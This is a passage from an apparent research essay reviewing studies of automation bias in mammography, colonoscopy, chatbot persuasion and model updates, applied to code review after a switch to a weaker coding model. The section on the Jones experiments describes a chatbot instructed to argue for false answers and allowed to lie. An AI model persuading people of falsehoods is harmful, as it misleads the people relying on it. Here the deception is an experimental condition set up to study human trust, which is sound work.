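The readers coped better with the AI's false alarms. On 14 images without cancer that the AI had wrongly marked, their median specificity, the share they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal image on which six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI but only two did with it, even though the AI had placed three marks on the image. Perhaps the readers were more reluctant to call patients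 back in the second round, which would reduce both false alarms and detections. If code reviewers behave the same way, they will be better at dismissing a checker's false warning than at finding a bug it missed.

Looking at less of the image can be harmless. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* used 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and found that radiologists were more accurate overall with AI. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that the 12 participants looked at the cancers for longer, 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, and spent less time on the rest of the breast. Letting a good aid direct attention can therefore be sensible, but it becomes dangerous if the aid gets worse and reviewers keep the habit, for example by still reading only the files that the model's summary describes as risky.

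In an editorial on the British study, Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, warned that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good AI might overlook a change in its performance after a software update (reported in Hall 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). This is an expert's judgement, since the study didn't include an update. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that approved mammography models receive regular updates. Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of representative cases, so that it doesn't have to rely on radiologists noticing a change.

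### Colonoscopy on days without AI

Losing the aid altogether is the most extreme downgrade. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and the AI marks possible growths on the screen. After the centres introduced the AI in late 2021, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

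The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. If the AI caused the drop, it did so despite the doctors' long experience. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

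But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were busier and may have seen different kinds of patients. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of why more than a third of the patients had been referred or how long the doctors spent looking. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest drops, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

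Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, compared with 28.4% before the AI arrived, which adds to the doubt. That difference wasn't statistically significant. Patients with fewer adenomas, or more hurried examinations, could have lowered the rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that regular use of AI had made the doctors worse at finding adenomas without it. If so, randomised trials may overstate the benefit of AI, because they compare it with doctors whose unaided performance has already declined.

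Even if the AI caused the drop in detection rate, the drop doesn't show that the doctors lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and focused when they have to work without it. In a published response, Levartovsky and Kopylov suggest that doctors may wait for the AI's marks instead of searching systematically. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in a letter that doctors practise a task less once a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention to other parts of the job. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice without AI and separate records of performance with and without it. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say their study is meant to generate hypotheses, and call for trials to determine whether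 the effect is real.

A newer study found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
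|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors showed a statistically significant improvement while using AI. Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. The experienced doctors may have had little to lose, since the AI hadn't significantly improved their results. The study also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in finding those.

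Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, any harm might fade once people get used to working without the aid, which would point to a change in attention more than a loss of skill. In the gauge-monitoring experiments, people stayed more alert when the automation's reliability alternated. But if Pedersen and colleagues are right, switching between models every day might instead leave reviewers with habits that suit only the better model.

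### How reading a scan differs from reviewing code

Reading a mammogram takes much less time than a thorough code review. AuntMinnie reports that median reading times in the British study ranged from 25 seconds for images without AI marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. Code reviewers can spend anything from a few seconds to several hours on a change, so they have more room than mammogram readers to increase or reduce their scrutiny after a downgrade.

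Code reviewers can also run the code. A radiologist who is unsure about a mammogram has to call the patient back for more tests, but automated tests can reject a faulty change within minutes, however much the reviewer trusts the model. The medical results are therefore probably too pessimistic for bugs that tests catch. They are more relevant to misunderstood requirements or security holes that no test covers, especially if the same model wrote both the code and the tests.

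Radiologists and software reviewers also learn of mistakes differently. The British researchers used tissue results or three years of follow-up to determine which patients had cancer, and a radiologist may wait as long to learn that a reading was wrong. Software bugs can also surface late. But a hospital can go back to the stored image and the AI's marks, while a merged code change may have no record of which model wrote it.

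## Chatbot advice that is always right or always wrong: what feedback does

The students who classified ships saw the correct answer after every decision, but radiologists and code reviewers often have to wait for it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Cameron Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how much that feedback matters. The advice came from a chatbot that argued for it in conversation, much as a coding model explains the changes it proposes.

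### Five conversations with a chatbot

Participants first answered 30 questions, each with two possible answers, and rated how sure they were. Half the questions were about physics, and the rest covered probability, logic and general knowledge. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (it falls). In the first experiment, people got 49% of the answers right, no better than guessing.

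They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" chatbot always argued for the correct answer, an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer, and a "mixed" one argued for each half the time. People in the feedback groups saw the correct answer after each conversation.

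In the fifth conversation, which was the test, the chatbot now argued against the participant's original answer in every group, and Jones and colleagues counted how many participants it persuaded. So "helpful" and "unhelpful" describe only the chatbot's record in the first four conversations. In Experiment 3, even the helpful chatbot argued for a wrong answer in the fifth.

| Experiment | Participants | Feedback | Fifth question | Followed the chatbot on the fifth question |
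|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | One they felt unsure about | Helpful 95%, mixed 80%, unhelpful 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | One they felt unsure about | Helpful 90%, mixed 88%, unhelpful 89% |
| 3 | 420 students | Yes | One they had right and felt surest about | Helpful 67%, unhelpful 21% |
| 3 | (same experiment) | No | One they had right and felt surest about | Helpful 38%, unhelpful 48% |
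| 4 | 386 adults recruited online | Yes | One they felt sure about, right or wrong | Helpful 90%, mixed 55% |

### What feedback changed

Without feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. Experiment 3 is the best evidence for this because it randomly assigned people to feedback or no feedback, whereas Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times. It was also a harder test for the chatbot, since participants were on average 95% sure of the correct answer it argued against. The figure was higher for the chatbot that had been wrong, 48% against 38%, but the gap isn't statistically significant. The chatbot's record therefore made no detectable difference, and the gap is no sign that people preferred the bad adviser.

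The 61% in Experiment 1 is less alarming than it looks, even though these people had just watched the chatbot fail four times. They felt unsure about the question, the chatbot was right about half the time in that last conversation, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. In Experiment 3, 21% followed the unhelpful chatbot, which was not reliably above the chance rate of only about 3%.

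The group in which 67% gave up a right answer comes closest to a downgrade. Feedback had shown these people that the chatbot got four answers right, and then it argued for a wrong one on a question they had already answered correctly. Among people who had the same helpful chatbot but no feedback, 38% gave up the right answer. Each group had only about 50 people, but the gap suggests that feedback can make people more vulnerable to a good adviser's first mistakes, because it has confirmed that the adviser is good. A team that gets test results promptly while using a strong model could be in the same position on the first day after a silent downgrade. The feedback would start to help only once it showed some failures.

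Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and then falls, rather than building up. In Experiment 4, the chatbot persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation. After four correct answers the figure was 90%, which wasn't a significant rise. This comparison is slightly unfair because the chatbot mostly defended true answers in the first conversation but did so only half the time in the last. When the researchers compared conversations with the same mix of true and false answers, the figure rose from 74% to 90%. So a good record probably adds some trust, though most of it is there from the start. Reviewers might therefore trust a weaker model too much even if they carried over no trust from the stronger one.

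People without feedback resisted many of the false answers. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the chatbot disagreed with them, it persuaded 81% if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Under the delta rule, every error a person notices should lower trust, but rejecting the chatbot's wrong answers didn't make people any less likely to follow it in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to decide that the chatbot was unreliable. A code reviewer who behaved like these students would reject one faulty change and then check the next no more carefully.

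People's stated opinions reflected a chatbot's record slightly better than their behaviour did. In Experiment 2, the record had no effect on what people did, but they still said that the helpful chatbot had been wrong less often, rating it 3.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.0 for each of the others.

### One-line hints and human advisers

Half the people in Experiment 3 had no conversation and saw only a message such as "The correct answer is", followed by the chatbot's choice. This persuaded 17% of them on the fifth question, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Feedback worked in much the same way in both groups. Among people who saw only the message, 25% of those given feedback followed hints from a helpful source and 6% followed hints from an unhelpful one, compared with 19% and 16% of those given no feedback. People seem to have learned whether the source was worth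 following, and the conversation made the hints more persuasive. If this applies to code, a model that explains its changes fluently may get more of its errors past review than one that submits the same code without comment.

In Experiment 4, some people got advice from another participant instead of the chatbot. Over all five conversations, people's final answers agreed with the chatbot 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65% of the time. A good record also helped the chatbot much more than it helped human advisers. In the last conversation, people followed the helpful chatbot 90% of the time and the mixed one 55%. They followed helpful human advisers 51% of the time and mixed ones 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

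This doesn't show that people trust machines more than they would trust a knowledgeable colleague. The human advisers were ordinary participants who had to defend an assigned answer, often on a subject they knew little about. Even when that answer was true, they said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the chatbot. Their messages were also about a quarter as long as the chatbot's. The chatbot's 90% matters more for a change of model, because the chatbot still benefited from its good record even though it was wrong in about half of those last conversations.

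People who rated themselves more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade about it, though those who said they enjoyed thinking hard were slightly harder to persuade. Only 3% of the expertise ratings were "advanced", so the expertise result is weak evidence about professional developers.

### Differences from a change of model

The chatbot's quality differed between groups but, except in the fifth conversation, didn't change during use. People who got the unhelpful chatbot only had to correct their general expectations, while a reviewer who has worked with a strong model for months also has to unlearn expectations based on its good record. The drop to 21% after four errors is therefore probably faster than a team should expect after a downgrade. The extra delay would be fairly small if reviewers learn by the delta rule, which quickly discounts old results.

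The questions were also very hard to check unaided. Participants couldn't physically test the canoe question, for example, and the instructions ruled out looking things up. Code reviewers have better ways to check, so the results without feedback probably overstate how often a competent reviewer would accept a wrong change. They may be more accurate for someone reviewing an unfamiliar part of the codebase with few tests.

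The unhelpful chatbot had instructions to persuade people of falsehoods and permission to lie. A weaker coding model makes mistakes without any such instruction, and is right most of the time. Its individual mistakes should be easier to catch, because no skilled argument supports them, but its record makes it much harder to recognise as the weaker model. In the earlier invented example, the weaker model gets 20% of its changes wrong, so there is a 41% chance that its first four changes contain no errors. The participants saw the unhelpful chatbot fail four times out of four. Even with perfect feedback, a reviewer would need to see far more outcomes than they did to recognise the weaker model.

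The mixed chatbot is a slightly better comparison, though it still gives much worse advice than a usable coding model. In Experiment 1, the share of people it persuaded when it disagreed with them fell from 77% in the first conversation to 54% in the fourth.

Finally, participants earned nothing extra for correct answers and faced no consequences for wrong ones. Reviewers who will have to repair the code have more reason to be careful, so a coding model would probably persuade them less than the chatbot persuaded participants.

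### Carry-over from one task to the next

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied what people do with their beliefs about an AI when they switch to a new task. In the study, 240 American adults did three tasks, in random order, with the same simulated assistant. Its scripted answers were right 30% of the time for finding grammar errors, 60% for planning a day trip and 90% for answering questions about pictures. In each of a task's ten rounds, people chose to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

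People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next task with an estimate three to four points higher. This matters because the more accurate people thought the AI was, the more often they let it answer.

Biswas and colleagues treat any such link as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict. Someone who knows little about an assistant can reasonably take its good answers about pictures as weak evidence that it can also plan a trip.

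It is also unclear how much of the link is carry-over. Some people think highly of any AI, and they would give high estimates after one task and before the next even if they learned nothing from the first. When Biswas and colleagues compared each person only with themselves, the link shrank to 0.4 points for every ten and was no longer statistically significant. That check may underestimate the carry-over, because it has only two changes of task per person and someone who starts the second task with a high estimate will tend to finish it with one too.

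The AI's actual accuracy is a better guide, because chance decided which task came first. Each extra ten points of accuracy in one task raised the starting belief in the next by about 0.9 points, so a person coming from the 90% task would start about five points higher than one coming from the 30% task. Each accuracy level always went with the same kind of task, so the tasks themselves may explain part of this. The carry-over looks real but small, at least when people get feedback every time and can see that the task has changed.

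Once people had started a task, their beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. The researchers calculated the ideal change from people's own predictions, made at the start, of how one correct or one incorrect answer would change their estimate. Only about half the recorded changes passed the strictest check on those predictions, but looser checks gave nearly the same result.

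Moving between tasks resembles moving between models because in both cases people carry a belief formed under one error rate into work with a different one, inside a familiar tool, and have to correct it from experience. But a new task gives people an obvious reason to reconsider. Participants went through a tutorial before each task, and the researchers asked them for a new estimate before it began. A team that switches from Opus to Sonnet continues the same project, and if the switch is unannounced, nothing prompts the reviewer to form a new belief. The whole of the old belief would then carry over, at least at first, rather than just a few points of it.

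The comparison is less clear when the switch is announced. A new model name might prompt a fresh start, much as a new task does. But the old model's record on the same kind of code seems more relevant to its replacement than a record in grammar is to trip planning, especially if both models come from the same provider. Reviewers would then have better reason to carry their belief over, and would be more mistaken if the new model turned out much weaker.

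### How late feedback reaches a code reviewer

In code review, automated tests and builds are the closest equivalent to the feedback in these experiments, since many finish within minutes. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) lists failed tests among the reasons fixes written by AI agents aren't merged. But a rejected change isn't always a bad one. Sometimes the testing infrastructure broke or a better alternative replaced the change, and in 23 cases the cause was a problem with the provider, such as a developer hitting a rate limit. Reviewers also get no feedback from tests about errors that no test covers.

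For those, reviewers depend on what happens after the merge, and by then they have usually moved on to other work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to fix performance problems, found that the median accepted change was merged 1.2 hours after it was opened. A reviewer may count each merge that causes no complaint as a success, which inflates trust. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes by AI agents and concluded that a successful merge isn't a reliable sign of good code.

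A later fix is better evidence that a change was defective. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 4,505 merged changes by AI agents in popular open-source projects for 30 days each. They looked for later fixes to the same files, then used human checks and a language model to identify those that repaired a problem the original change had introduced. About 4.5% of the changes received such a fix, half of them within the first week. The true share of defective changes could be much higher, because some bugs may not have been found within the 30 days.

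The reviewer who let the error through may not hear about the fix, either. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the same AI agent had opened 69.6% of these repairs. If a different person approves the repair, the original reviewer gets no feedback.

Fixes are also too rare to reveal a downgrade quickly. Suppose a weaker model doubles the share of changes that need a fix within a month, from 4.5% to 9%. A reviewer who approves 20 changes has a 40% chance of seeing no fixes a month later if the stronger model wrote them, and a 15% chance if the weaker model did. A month without fixes is therefore poor evidence that the model is as good as before.

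Counting only bug fixes would be quicker but misleading. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the week after an AI-written change than after other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a change that added a feature. They were busier in general, and the small difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance.

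Reverts, which undo a merged change, are a less clear sign of failure than they seem, because they can take months and the rates depend heavily on how researchers count them. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, allowed 90 days for a revert and reported rates from 6.1% to 14.5% for five coding agents, compared with 11.5% for people. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) gives 1.1% for Claude Code and 1.6% for people, but it counts individual commits (the smaller steps that make up a pull request). Kraishan searched for revert messages on the file that each change had edited most, which could pick up reverts of somebody else's work and misses bad code that a developer rewrote without reverting. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) leaves reverts out of its main results because teams also undo changes when they redesign or tidy up the software.

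Incidents in live software are the hardest feedback to ignore, but they can come minutes or many months after release. An incident may also have several causes, and people can easily blame the wrong one. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval battle game with one AI adviser for defence and another for attack. Players saw their final score after each game, which lasted up to seven minutes. After a bad result, those who had attacked early often attacked later in the next game, although the timing of their defence mattered more. No group got faster feedback for comparison, so the study can't show that the delay caused the mistake.

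A temporary downgrade makes this kind of mistake likely in code review. Suppose a team uses up its limit on a strong model and switches to a weaker one for a week. At the pace Takerngsaksiri and colleagues measured, at least half the fixes that the weaker model's code needs within a month would arrive after the strong model was back. Reviewers could easily blame the strong model for those faults unless the team had recorded which model wrote each change.

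## Experiments that replace the model during use

The earlier experiments changed how often an aid was right, or took the aid away. A team that switches tiers changes the model but keeps the same interface. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) did this in *What Lies Beneath?* with two real face recognition models, without telling people which one they were using.

### A hidden switch between two models

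The task came from Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website where people identify soldiers in old photographs. A user submits a portrait, a face recognition model returns a ranked list of similar faces, and the user compares them with the portrait. Mohanty and colleagues recruited 252 people online and gave each of them eight searches. For each search, they randomly chose whether the list came from a 2017 Microsoft model or its 2021 successor.

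Average precision, which is high when the true matches appear near the top of the list, was 0.79 for the new model and 0.41 for the old one. The new model found 76% of the true matches, and the old one found 54%. The new model's lists averaged 20 faces, compared with 378 for the old model.

After each search, people rated the model's accuracy from -100 to 100. From the second search on, they also judged whether the model had changed since the previous search. To help them, the screen showed the number of results, the waiting time and their own accuracy rating for the current and previous searches.

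Participants were right 48.87% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. When the model had changed, they noticed in 56.98% of cases. When it hadn't, they recognised this in only 38.38% of cases and reported a change in the other 61.62%, slightly more often than when there was one. The figures fit the explanation that people tended to answer "different" whether or not the model had changed. This is simpler than Mohanty and colleagues' conclusion that people were better at identifying changes than at noticing that nothing had changed.

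### Why people rated the models correctly but missed the switch

The same people gave the new model an average rating of 33.62 and the old one 18.32, a difference too large to be chance. So they responded to the better model's quality even though they couldn't tell when they were using it.

Both results can be true because the average ratings draw on about 1,000 searches with each model, while a person judging a switch had only two searches to compare. The paper's test statistic implies that single ratings had a standard deviation of about 56 points, nearly four times the difference between the models. Much of this variation probably came from the portraits. Nearly every search used a new one, and some had no true match in the database, so even a good model could return only strangers for them.

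If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, someone who used each model once would rate the better one higher only about 58% of the time. The size of the gap between two ratings is even less informative, since it would average about 65 points when the model changed and 64 when it didn't. Yet people judged whether the model had changed mainly by differences in perceived accuracy. (According to the paper's results section, these differences made people more likely to report a change, which makes more sense than the opposite description in its methods section.) Differences in the number of results and in waiting time had no detectable influence, although the researchers had slowed some searches to 12 seconds. People may have attributed a long list of results to the portrait, or a slow search to the website.

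Code reviewers have a similar problem, because one pull request corrects a spelling mistake and the next rewrites the login system. A reviewer who finds three faults in the login change can't easily tell whether the model got worse or the task got harder. A team that averaged its records over several hundred changes might see a drop in quality that no reviewer had noticed. The style of the output may not reveal the switch either, since Tian found in *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) that a cheaper model that takes over a conversation drifts towards the earlier model's style.

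As with the ship-classifying students, regular questions kept people thinking about the model, which probably made a switch easier to notice than it would be in code review. But people used each model for only a few minutes, and a developer who has worked with one model for months might be more likely to notice a switch. Mohanty and colleagues saw no improvement over the seven comparisons, but seven is too few to show whether people get better with experience.

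### What the better model changed

| People's results | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the matches in the list that they found | 56.05% | 62.64% |
| Share of their reported matches that were correct | 80.59% | 81.10% |
| False matches when the list contained no true match | 25.40% | 27.5% |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. Mohanty and colleagues describe the improvement as minimal, given how much better the new model is.

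That probably understates the benefit, because the first row counts only the true matches that were in the model's list. The old model left out 46% of the true matches and the new one 24%. When these omissions are included, person and model together identified about 30% of all true matches with the old model and 48% with the new one. This is a rough estimate because it multiplies averages from different sets of searches. Still, the main harm from a weaker model may be what it leaves out. Checking every face in the list can't recover one that isn't there, just as reading a code change closely may not reveal a missing case.

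With the old model, people also spent 16.7 seconds longer on each search, compared one more face and scrolled past about 12 more results. But the old model's lists were almost 20 times as long, and people spent 0.61 seconds less on each comparison, so longer review times alone don't show that people took more care with the weaker model. Review time per pull request could similarly rise after a downgrade if the weaker model writes longer changes.

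Believing that the model had switched made almost no difference. People who believed it made about as many comparisons as others and spent about as long on them. They scrolled past two more results on average, but this effect was barely statistically significant, and the researchers tested four effects without correcting for the number of tests.

The experiment doesn't show that reviewers ignore a switch they know about. People recorded their belief about whether the model was different after finishing the search, so they may have formed it too late to affect how they searched. They were also unsure of it, and a person can think a model is different without thinking it is worse.

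### Ten users who could choose their model

Mohanty and colleagues also studied people who knew there were two models. In April 2023, Civil War Photo Sleuth added the new model and a button for switching between it and the old one. Over two weeks, ten regular users each investigated ten photographs and kept a diary. They knew which model was new, but the researchers did not tell them how it differed.

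They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both together for 19. Seven of the ten favoured the new model overall. Several liked its shorter lists, and one wrote that after 50 results from the old model "you kinda give up". Others enjoyed browsing the old model's long lists, and one of them also thought it was more accurate.

Users' explanations of the difference often contradicted each other. One thought the new model concentrated on eyes and nose shape, and another thought it looked at hairstyle first. A third decided it could read writing on the photographs. Two felt the old model was slower, although both models took the same time. The label "new" may have contributed to the preference. The study didn't measure whether anyone identified more soldiers correctly.

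These users knew the subject and the old model well and could run both models on the same photograph, but they still disagreed about what had changed. A reviewer who learns that the team has switched from Opus to Sonnet has less information, unless somebody runs both models on the same task. The reviewer might become more careful in general, but still wouldn't know which parts of the code now need more attention.

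### How a better model can make the team worse

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that an update can make a model more accurate and still make the people using it perform worse. Knowing where a model fails can matter more to them than knowing how often it fails. In their example, a doctor has learned that an AI is reliable for elderly patients. An update raises its overall accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the remaining errors now fall on elderly patients, and the doctor still trusts it for them.

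A shorter version of the paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), describes the game the researchers used to test the idea. Online workers inspected objects on an assembly line with an AI called Marvin, which labelled each object as defective or not and was right 80% of the time at first. The worker could accept the label, or get a perfect answer and earn nothing on that object. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16.

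Under these rules, accepting all of Marvin's labels earned nothing on average, because 80 correct labels brought in $3.20 and 20 wrong ones cost $3.20. Workers could make money only by learning where Marvin failed. Its errors followed a simple pattern, such as failing on blue squares, and workers saw the result after every object. The right labels were random, so nobody could learn to do the job without Marvin.

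The game lasted 150 rounds. At round 75, most workers got an update that raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group, the new errors were a subset of the old ones (for instance, only small blue squares). For another, Marvin began to mislabel objects it had previously labelled correctly. For a third group, the error pattern stayed the same.

Workers did better after the update that introduced no new kinds of error. Workers whose updated AI made new kinds of error did worse than those who had no update, even though the updated AI was more accurate. Their earnings fell after round 75, then levelled off as they learned the new pattern of errors.

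Under these payments, an update could erase most of a worker's earnings. A worker who knew the original pattern perfectly would accept 80 of every 100 labels and earn $3.20. If all 15 of the updated model's errors fell among those 80, the same choices would earn $2.60 and lose $2.40, leaving 20 cents. If they all fell among the 20 objects the worker already distrusted, earnings would stay at $3.20, and could reach $3.40 once the worker noticed that five of those objects were now safe to accept.

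The game's steep penalty for mistakes makes it especially sensitive to new errors, and a simple error pattern like blue squares makes old habits especially useful. Coding models fail in less regular ways, and Bansal and colleagues report that workers learned a pattern less well when it involved more features or some randomness. Reviewers may therefore know less about where a model fails than these workers did, so they would also have less to unlearn.

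### The compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update fits what users have already learned with a compatibility score. It is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right:

compatibility = cases both models get right ÷ cases the old model gets right

A score of 100% means the new model makes no new errors, and a score of 0% means it fails wherever the old one succeeded. The score excludes cases the old model got wrong, since a user who has learned to distrust the model on those cases is already watching for errors.

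Bansal and colleagues trained six prediction models on 200 examples and then retrained them on 5,000. Two models predicted reoffending, two predicted loan default and two predicted death in hospital. All six improved with retraining, but their compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%. At 40%, the retrained model fails on 60% of the cases its predecessor handled correctly. Few real updates involve 25 times as much training data, so these scores may be unusually low.

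The score applies equally to a downgrade. In this invented example, a strong model gets 90 of 100 coding tasks right and a weak one gets 75.

| | Weak model right | Weak model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model right | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| Strong model wrong | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Compatibility is 70 ÷ 90, or 78%. The weak model makes 25 errors, 20 of them on tasks where the strong model was reliable and the reviewer has learned not to check.

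If the reviewer catches 80% of errors on the ten tasks where the strong model used to fail and 20% everywhere else, 2 of the strong model's 10 errors escape review. After an unnoticed switch to the weaker model, 1 of the 5 errors on those ten tasks escapes, along with 16 of the 20 errors on other tasks. The total rises from 2 to 17, although the weaker model makes only two and a half times as many errors. Reviewing every task closely enough to catch 80% of errors would reduce the total to 5.

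Unlike an upgrade, a downgrade can never reach 100% compatibility. In this example, the weak model gets 75 of 100 tasks right, so it can match at most 75 of the strong model's 90 successes. That limits compatibility to 83% and means at least 15 new errors. If the weak model got all ten of the strong model's failures right, all 25 of its errors would be new and compatibility would be 72%. The loss of accuracy therefore causes most of the new errors, and the rest depend on how differently the two models fail.

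Developers can influence that part. Training normally adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its answers are from the correct ones. Bansal and colleagues add a second penalty:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old model got right

A larger λ puts more weight on avoiding new errors during training. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), an account by members of the same team, notes that developers can gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but that each further gain reduces accuracy more.

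One variant of the penalty makes the new model imitate the old one's answers, including its mistakes. Distillation, which trains a small, cheap model to copy a larger one, works the same way. Bansal and colleagues see copied mistakes as a drawback because they reduce accuracy, but a reviewer who already knows the larger model's weak points would catch them more easily than new ones. If a provider distils its cheaper tier from its best model, moving down within that provider's range might be safer than moving to an equally accurate model from a competitor. Nobody has tested this with code reviewers.

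### Telling people that the model has changed

In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) tested whether announcing a switch of AI could restore trust after an AI had performed badly.

The study's 300 participants saw pictures of shapes or animals with a simulated AI's identification of each, and judged whether the identification was correct. Half the pictures were familiar, such as a circle or a dog. The rest were obscure animals or invented shapes, so participants had almost no way to check the answer. The AI was right on 80% of the first ten pictures, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Participants got no feedback, but they could recognize errors on familiar pictures, such as a rectangle labeled a circle.

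The first change was in effect an unannounced downgrade, and people noticed it. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 in the shape task and from 4.42 to 3.72 in the animal task. These ratings don't translate into percentages, so they can't show whether trust fell enough, but the drop seems modest given that the AI went from mostly right to mostly wrong.

Before the last ten pictures, some participants saw a message from the AI. Depending on the group, it apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better or announced that its underlying model had been updated. The AI then improved by the same amount for everyone. People who saw the update message finished with about 0.7 points more trust than those who saw no message. They also trusted the AI more than they had at the start, when it was just as accurate. A promise to do better had no clear effect.

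So the word "update" raised trust more than the AI's performance justified. In this case the AI really had improved. Pareek and colleagues didn't test the same message before a decline, but people would not have known it was false until they saw some errors. The message also admitted that trust had suffered and expressed hope of regaining it, so the word "update" may not explain the whole increase. The comparison between messages covers only stated trust, which was a poor guide to what people did in several of the earlier experiments.

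People were also more likely to accept the AI's answer on an unfamiliar picture, which they couldn't check, if it had just identified a familiar one correctly. The odds were about 1.6 times as high. Judging a model this way works well if it is equally reliable on both kinds of task. But a cheaper coding model might match the expensive one on routine functions, which reviewers can check quickly, and do much worse on code that runs several tasks at once. Reviewers who judged it by the routine functions would then trust it too much on the code they are least able to check.

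*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) found that people's trust in a model depends on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observe in use. A notice that includes the weaker model's success rate might therefore lower trust more than one that mentions only the change of model.

### Showing people what changed

An alternative is to show users the change. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people trained a software agent to collect coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, they corrected its moves, and the system then offered a replacement agent that matched their corrections better. Most participants saw the two agents side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

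The choice of demonstration made a large difference. When the replacement was worse overall, people who saw both agents on the grid they had just corrected chose correctly 42.0% of the time. Those who saw a grid where the agents' scores differed most chose correctly 72.7% of the time.

Solomon and colleagues attribute the poor choices to a habit of assuming that updates help, but the evidence people saw may have been part of the problem. A replacement could do better on the grid they had corrected and worse on most others, so someone who accepted it might have correctly judged what was on the screen. People had also asked for these changes themselves, which gave them more reason for optimism than a developer has when a usage limit forces a switch to a cheaper model.

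Another group received only a notice that the agent had been updated, and the system adopted every replacement automatically. At the end, everyone chose whether to play a final round themselves or let their agent play, with a bonus that depended on the score. Among people who had seen the most revealing grids, those who let their agent play had better agents than those who played themselves. No other group showed this difference, and people who received only the notice could not tell whether their agent was good enough to rely on.

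For a change of coding model, the equivalent would be to run both models on the same tasks and show reviewers the cases where one succeeds and the other fails, which are also the cases that lower the compatibility score. A comparison on a task that both models do easily would reassure reviewers but be nearly useless. Participants were about equally satisfied with both kinds of demonstration, so their opinions wouldn't have revealed this difference.

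### A claim without a traceable source

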